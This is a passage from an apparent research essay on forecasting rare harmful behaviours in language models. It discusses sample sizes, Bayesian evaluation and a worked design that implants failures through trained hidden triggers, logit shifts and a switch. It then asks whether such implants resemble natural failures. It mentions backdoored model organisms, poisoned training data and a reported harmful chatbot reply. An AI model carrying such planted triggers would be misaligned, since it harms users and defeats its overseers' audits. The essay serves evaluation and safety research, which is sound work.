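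Starting with a prior avoids this, because a run of zeros then lowers the estimated probability without making it zero. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) keep a probability distribution over each prompt's pass rate. They sample next from the prompt they expect to most reduce uncertainty about how many prompts have pass rates above a threshold. This took 43–44% fewer outputs than sampling every prompt equally on two tests of agents, and over 50% fewer on a test comparing chat answers. It offered little advantage on a set of harmful requests where nearly every prompt produced the same refusals, and tests of rare failures mostly resemble that case.

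Kher and colleagues also warn that ordinary confidence intervals assume a sample size fixed in advance. A tester who stops when the results look good enough cannot use those intervals unchanged.

Which prompts need the most outputs depends on what is being forecast. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) predicts the share of prompts on which a model succeeds at least once in k attempts, where "success" can mean complying with a harmful request. Almost every prompt with a high probability of success succeeds within a few attempts, so the prediction for large k depends on the prompts with low probabilities, and the method concentrates on those. A forecast of worst-query risk depends on the prompts with the highest probabilities, so it needs more outputs from those instead.

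Kazdan and colleagues' treatment of zeros could be useful for both. They assume that the probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it directly to the raw counts, so a prompt with no successes in 100 attempts isn't treated as having a probability of zero. The method used 10,000 outputs spread over 100 to 200 problems, and predicted the results of much longer sampling better than earlier methods, one of which consistently predicted too few successes. They had 10,000 attempts per problem to check against, so they could not test accuracy for probabilities below about 1 in 10,000.

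Another way to reduce the number of outputs is to test only a random subset of the prompts. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025), a paper on how many outputs it takes to get an unsafe one, makes each prompt's chance of selection, capped at 1, inversely proportional to the square root of the number of outputs its test is expected to need. Below the cap, a prompt expected to need four times as many outputs is half as likely to be selected.

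When the failure is a fixed word or sentence, computing its exact log-probability saves far more passes than any of these. A test with 100,000 passes can then cover 100,000 queries, and in the example above the ten highest probabilities would range from about 0.3 to 0.6 instead of 0.01 to 0.1.

### Checking the model organism

The amount of work needed to establish the true rate depends on how the failure got into the model. If it came from training on a mixture of good and bad data, confirming a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% takes about ten million outputs, and the count has to be repeated if the model is retrained with a different random seed.

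A trained trigger needs fewer outputs because the researcher already knows q. If the trigger fires 90% of the time, 11 triggered outputs are enough to estimate the firing rate to within about 10%. The test also needs about three million clean outputs to show that leaks are rare enough for a q of 1 in 100,000.

An external switch needs no outputs to confirm its rate, though the ordinary model behind it may need the same check for unintended failures.

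### How many forecasts reveal a bias

Let p₁ be the true share of forecasts that are too low. To tell it from the 50% expected of an unbiased method, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, a test needs

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (0.5 − p₁)]²

independent forecasts. For the 34% that Jones and colleagues found for fixed outputs, n is about 75. For the 24% they found on misaligned actions it is 27, and for a slight bias of 45% it is about 780.

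Measuring the average size of the bias takes a similar number of forecasts. If log errors have a standard deviation of 1, detecting an average bias of a factor of two takes about 87.

Overlapping evaluation sets are not independent. Jones and colleagues drew 1,000 evaluation sets from each pool, of which at most 100 could have been free of overlap. Their 76 worst-query forecasts for the largest deployments seem just enough to detect a share of 34%, but the four models tested on each subject answered the same queries. If the four forecasts for a subject always erred in the same direction, the test would have only 19 independent results, and its chance of detecting the bias would fall to about 17%.

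*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* handles this better. In its experiment on toxic user prompts, it splits each held-out set of prompts at random 200 times, averages the errors within each set, and reports the median over 40 sets. Each set counts as one result, so there are 40 results instead of 8,000. However, those 40 results come from five training seeds, and errors on sets tested on the same model may still be correlated.

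If each model supplies c forecasts whose errors have a correlation of ρ, a standard correction treats n forecasts as equivalent to n/(1 + (c − 1)ρ) independent ones. With five forecasts per model and a correlation of 0.3, a test would need 165 forecasts to match 75 independent ones.

### A worked design

The following design tests the Gumbel-tail forecast of behaviour frequency at three implanted rates: 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The failure is an answer that begins with one chosen nonsense token, so one forward pass through the model gives its probability. The implanted rate is the share of queries on which that probability exceeds 0.5. Each forecast uses 1,000 queries, and there are 100 separate evaluation sets.

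Three constructions produce the failure:

- A program shifts the token's logit on each query so that the elicitation scores follow a straight line, with the chosen share of queries above 0.5. This measures the method's sampling error when its assumption is true.
- Ten models, trained with different seeds, produce the token when a query contains a trigger. Each model gets ten of the evaluation sets.
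- A switch sends a chosen share of queries to a script that produces the token 90% of the time, and all other queries to the ordinary model. This is the control, since the ordinary model contains no sign of the failure. If forecasts for the trained trigger are no better than for the switch, the leaks told the method nothing useful.

When the true rate is 1 in a million, the tester would normally need 30 million clean queries per model, or 300 million for all ten, to show that leaks push the token's probability above 0.5 on fewer than one in ten million ordinary queries. A program can remove the need for these queries by capping the token's probability at 0.1 whenever the trigger or switch is inactive. The forecaster can still see smaller leaks, but no leak can affect the true rate. The tester should report how often the cap acts, because it changes the highest scores.

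Waiting for triggers to appear by chance would also waste effort, since at a rate of 1 in a million only about one set in 1,000 would contain one. The tester instead runs every set once without a trigger and once with a trigger added to one query, then weights the two results by how often each case would occur. The tester can use the same runs for all three rates, because only the weights change. At 1 in 10,000, the weights are 90.5% for no trigger and 9% for one. The remaining 0.5% of sets would contain two or more triggers, and covering them takes a few extra runs, which the tester needs only if that precision matters.

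| Part | Model passes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 100 sets | 100,000 |
| Ten trained models, ten sets each | 100,000 |
| One triggered query in each trained-model set | 100 |
| Firing rate, 100 triggered queries per model | 1,000 |
| Total | about 201,000 |

The logit-shift construction needs no model passes of its own, because the program sets its probabilities and a computer could draw them without a model. For the same reason, a computer can simulate what a forecaster would see with 100 sampled outputs per query. If the failure could take many forms, the tester would have to generate and check about 20 million outputs for the two groups of 100 sets.

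The tester fixes the scoring before the first run, since the choice can change which method scores best. The main results are the median log error and the share of forecasts that are too low, reported separately for each construction and rate. The results include evaluation sets that contain the trigger, and a failed fit counts as an infinite error, which is how Reichherzer and colleagues treat abstentions in their summaries. To compare several methods, the tester can add the loss of Parulekar and Liu at α = 1.5 and α = 2. They suggest setting ε to 1% of the smallest true rate divided by the largest error factor, which gives 10⁻¹¹ for a rate of 10⁻⁶ and a factor of 1,000.

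One hundred independent forecasts per construction and rate would have an 80% chance of revealing a bias if the true share of low forecasts were 36% or less. For the trained trigger, the hundred forecasts come from only ten models, so forecasts on the same model may be correlated. They are equivalent to at least 75 independent forecasts only if that correlation is below about 0.04. At a correlation of 0.2 they are equivalent to 36, and adding models would then help much more than adding evaluation sets to the same ten models.

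## Whether results on implanted failures carry over to natural ones

The design above would show how far off a forecast is for failures the tester implanted. A developer needs to know how far off it would be for failures nobody intended, and the two kinds may differ in ways that affect a forecast.

### Why an implanted failure may mislead

An implanted failure usually has one cause, one form and often a sharp trigger, whereas a natural failure may come from many parts of the training data, take many forms and become gradually more likely from one query to the next. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own model organism, whose behaviour depends on fictional facts stated outright in a small part of its training data. They warn that some auditing methods may work less well when a behaviour has more diffuse causes.

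The difference could mislead a tester in either direction. By the earlier calculation, the Gumbel-tail forecast is nearly always far too low for a hidden trigger, yet 72% of Jones and colleagues' worst-query forecasts for natural failures were within a factor of ten. A tester who saw only the first result might discard a useful method. A tester might also wrongly trust a method because it works on an implant whose scores follow a straight line, when the scores of natural failures follow a curve.

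The main argument for implants is that they let researchers measure errors they otherwise couldn't. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes that natural misalignment is hard to evaluate because the truth is often unknown and other influences are hard to control. In software security, Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues write in *LAVA* that without a supply of known bugs, nobody could measure how often a bug-finding tool misses bugs or raises false alarms. A failure on implants is strong evidence against a method, since a forecast that assumes a straight line, for example, should at least work on scores built to follow one. A success is weaker evidence because it applies only to failures distributed like the implant.

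Testers could also use several constructions and hope that natural failures fall between them. But in calculations, the Gumbel-tail forecast ranges from a thousand times too high for a uniform failure measured by sampling to 240,000 times too low for a hidden trigger. A developer could do little with a range that wide, and natural failures might still fall outside it.

A third defence is that some natural failures may also depend on a rare condition, which would make a trigger realistic. The model trained on poisoned fish recipes is a partial example, since the researchers chose the recipes but did not plan for a fishing trip to set off bad answers. Goodfire mentions Google's Gemini telling a user to die, but a single report like this isn't enough to tell whether something unusual in the conversation caused the answer or whether any user had a tiny chance of getting it. Running the same conversation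 many times would help distinguish the two.

Ordinary software provides clearer examples. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) describes a real bug in a mathematics library. The program checked whether either of two numbers was zero by checking whether their product was zero. A product can also come out as zero when it is outside the range of numbers the program can store, so the bug appeared only for certain pairs. In another case, a text library had the wrong entry for an accented letter.

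### What software testing found about inserted bugs

In error seeding, an engineer adds known bugs to a program, measures what share testing finds, and assumes testing has found the same share of the real bugs. Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* gives an exercise in which testing finds 73 of 100 seeded bugs and 219 real ones. The estimated number of real bugs is 219/0.73 = 300, so an estimated 81 remain. If the real bugs were half as likely to be found as the seeded ones, there would be 600, and 381 would remain.

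*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes a test of this assumption. The researchers took 17 programs that different people had written for the same task and made 408 faulty versions, each with one seeded bug. They measured difficulty by mean time to failure, which is closely related to a failure rate. Both the seeded bugs and the bugs the programmers had made by accident varied widely in difficulty. The researchers took this as support for the view that the two kinds are about equally hard to find. The support is limited, because two sets of bugs can cover the same range of difficulty and still contain very different shares of hard ones. The researchers also found that bugs of the same type were not equally hard to find, and that a seeded bug occasionally corrected an accidental one.

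Later experiments mostly used mutants, which are copies of a program with one small automatic change, such as a different arithmetic operator or a deleted statement. In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) compared mutants with 38 real bugs in a program from the European Space Agency. They also used seven smaller programs with bugs that people had inserted by hand and tried to make realistic. For each program, they drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests.

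On the space program, the tests found an average of 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real bugs. On the other seven programs, the share of handmade bugs they found was on average 22 percentage points lower than the share of mutants. A single test exposed a real bug in the space program 14% of the time on average, but a handmade bug in the other programs only 3.5% of the time. One likely reason is that the people who built the handmade set discarded any bug that 350 or more tests detected, about 38% of their initial collection.

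The share of tests that expose a bug is the software equivalent of behaviour frequency. Builders of model organisms choose that frequency, so an implant that is rarer than natural failures is not a problem in itself. The forecast depends on how the risk is spread across the remaining queries, which builders have less control over.

Just and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 357 real bugs in five Java programs and 230,000 mutants. For each bug, they ran the developers' tests with and without the test that exposed it, and checked whether including that test caught more mutants. It did for 73% of the bugs. Of the other 95, 32 would have needed better rules for making mutants, and 63 had no obvious artificial counterpart, most often because the algorithm itself was wrong. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) still lists as a weakness that mutants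 may include too many simple bugs and too few algorithmic ones.

The zero-product bug and the wrong letter were both among the 63. These real bugs depended on rare inputs, as in the third defence of implants, but the standard artificial bugs did not represent them. The result also weakens the argument for using several constructions, since about one real bug in six fell outside what the mutation rules could produce.

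How well artificial bugs match real ones depends heavily on the tool that makes them. Just and colleagues report that Namin and Kakarla repeated the study of the space program with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between catching artificial bugs and catching real ones. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing* compares four tools and finds that their artificial bugs behaved like 10% to 76% of the real ones, depending on the tool. It also finds that artificial bugs that look like real ones don't necessarily behave like them. Similarly, an implant that produces convincing harmful text could have an unrealistic spread of elicitation probabilities.

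In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) found only weak correlations between how many artificial bugs a set of software tests caught and how well it found real ones. But the test sets that caught the most artificial bugs were still significantly better at finding real bugs than random sets of the same size. Implanted failures might similarly help researchers improve a forecasting method without showing how large its errors will be in practice.

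The comparison with software is limited because most of these experiments measure whether a set of tests finds a bug at all, whereas a forecast depends on how many queries carry each level of risk. The experiments are better evidence about whether artificial faults cover the variety of real ones than about the size of forecast errors.

### Implanted and natural faults in trained models

In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) extended these comparisons to neural networks that classify data. They collected 86 real faults, such as mislabelled training data or an unsuitable loss function. They then took the corrected version of each network and inserted artificial faults, either in the data or code before training or in the network itself after training.

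They trained each version five times. For every test input, they recorded p, the share of runs in which the faulty network misclassified it and the correct network did not. To compare an artificial fault with a real one, they summed the smaller of the two values of p across all inputs and divided by the sum of the larger values. The result is 1 if the two faults behave identically and 0 if they never affect the same input.

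Faults inserted before training had a higher typical overlap with the real fault than those inserted into the finished model in 64 of the 86 cases. But their median overlap was still only about 0.15 to 0.25, depending on the kind of artificial fault. This suggests that training a failure into a model is more realistic than altering the finished model, though still far from reproducing a natural failure. The experiment provides little evidence about rare failures, because with five runs the smallest possible share above zero is 0.2.

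For language models, the closest evidence concerns how easily researchers can detect an implanted behaviour, or quirk. Szablewski and colleagues tested this on versions of each quirk that appeared about equally often. In the most realistic version, they changed part of the preference data in a model's original training instead of adding a separate round at the end. They then looked for the quirk with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. This succeeded 41% of the time on average across all the directly trained models, but only 11% of the time on the realistic versions and 16% on models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers.

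Changing the order of the training data made little difference for the one quirk tested this way. If the same is true of forecasts, ten models trained from one recipe with different seeds, as in the worked design, would capture much less of the relevant variation than models trained from several recipes.

Wang and colleagues found that some model organisms have damage that can't be detected from the rate of the implanted behaviour. Two models stated false facts about baking equally often, but one of them also got stuck repeating itself in ordinary conversation. An evaluation set consists mostly of ordinary queries, so such damage could distort the probabilities from which the forecast extrapolates.

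They also re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models with the logit lens, a tool that translates internal activations into words. The quirk was easier to read in models that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge (correlation 0.76). So a more realistic model organism can make detection harder in one respect and easier in another, and no single correction for artificiality would work for every method.

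In Goodfire's amplification experiments, both the implanted failures and the natural one left an early trace in the model's probabilities. A forecast that uses those probabilities needs such a trace. The sizes of the effects can't be compared, because the amplification strength was 1 for the backdoor, 0.3 for the bad medical advice and 20 for the natural failure. The natural failure was tested with only one prompt on a small model, and none of these studies measured how elicitation probabilities are distributed across queries.

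### Comparing elicitation scores directly

A tester can measure that distribution for a natural failure that is common enough to count, then compare it with the distribution for an implant:

1. Choose a natural failure that occurs in about 1 in 100 answers, and collect 10,000 queries from one source.
2. Measure the elicitation score of each query.
3. Build an implant with about the same overall failure rate, and measure it in the same way on queries from the same source.
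4. For each model, plot the logarithm of the share of queries above each score. Compare the slopes at the upper end and look for gaps or bends.
5. Make forecasts from small parts of both sets of queries, check them against the rest, and compare the size and direction of the errors.

Ahmed and colleagues' overlap measure would not be enough for this comparison, because it depends mostly on the largest probabilities. Suppose one query in 1,000 has a failure probability of 0.5 in both models, while the other 999 have a probability of 10⁻⁴ in one model and 10⁻⁶ in the other. The overlap is 0.84, although the models differ by a factor of 100 on nearly every query. Elicitation scores would show the difference. The overlap also depends on whether the same queries are dangerous in both models, whereas a forecast depends only on how many queries have each failure probability.

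A sharp trigger would be easy to recognise from a gap in the scores. If it appeared in 1% of the queries and the rest followed the straight line from the earlier example, the highest 100 scores would be near 2.25 and the next would be near −3.03. If the natural failure's scores fell gradually, the trigger would be a poor substitute for it. The tester could then use logit shifts to copy the natural distribution, lower all the scores until the failure was rare, and test the forecast at rates too low to measure by counting failures.

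The comparison needs many queries to be precise. With the 100 highest scores from each model, the standard error is about 14% for each fitted slope and about 20% for the difference between them. A 40% difference in slope would be barely detectable, although in the earlier example a slope 40% steeper would lower the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries by a factor of five. With 100,000 queries and the 1,000 highest scores, the standard error of the difference falls to about 6%.

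A common natural failure may also be distributed differently from a rare one. Testers could partly check this with saved copies of a model from different stages of training. In Goodfire's experiment, the natural failure occurred in 1 of 300 outputs after 30% of the training and in 1 of 100 at the end. Measuring such a failure on many queries at each stage would show whether the distribution keeps its shape when the failure is rarer. If the upper end of the distribution bends, lowering all the scores would produce an unrealistic implant, and the tester would need to build the bend into it.
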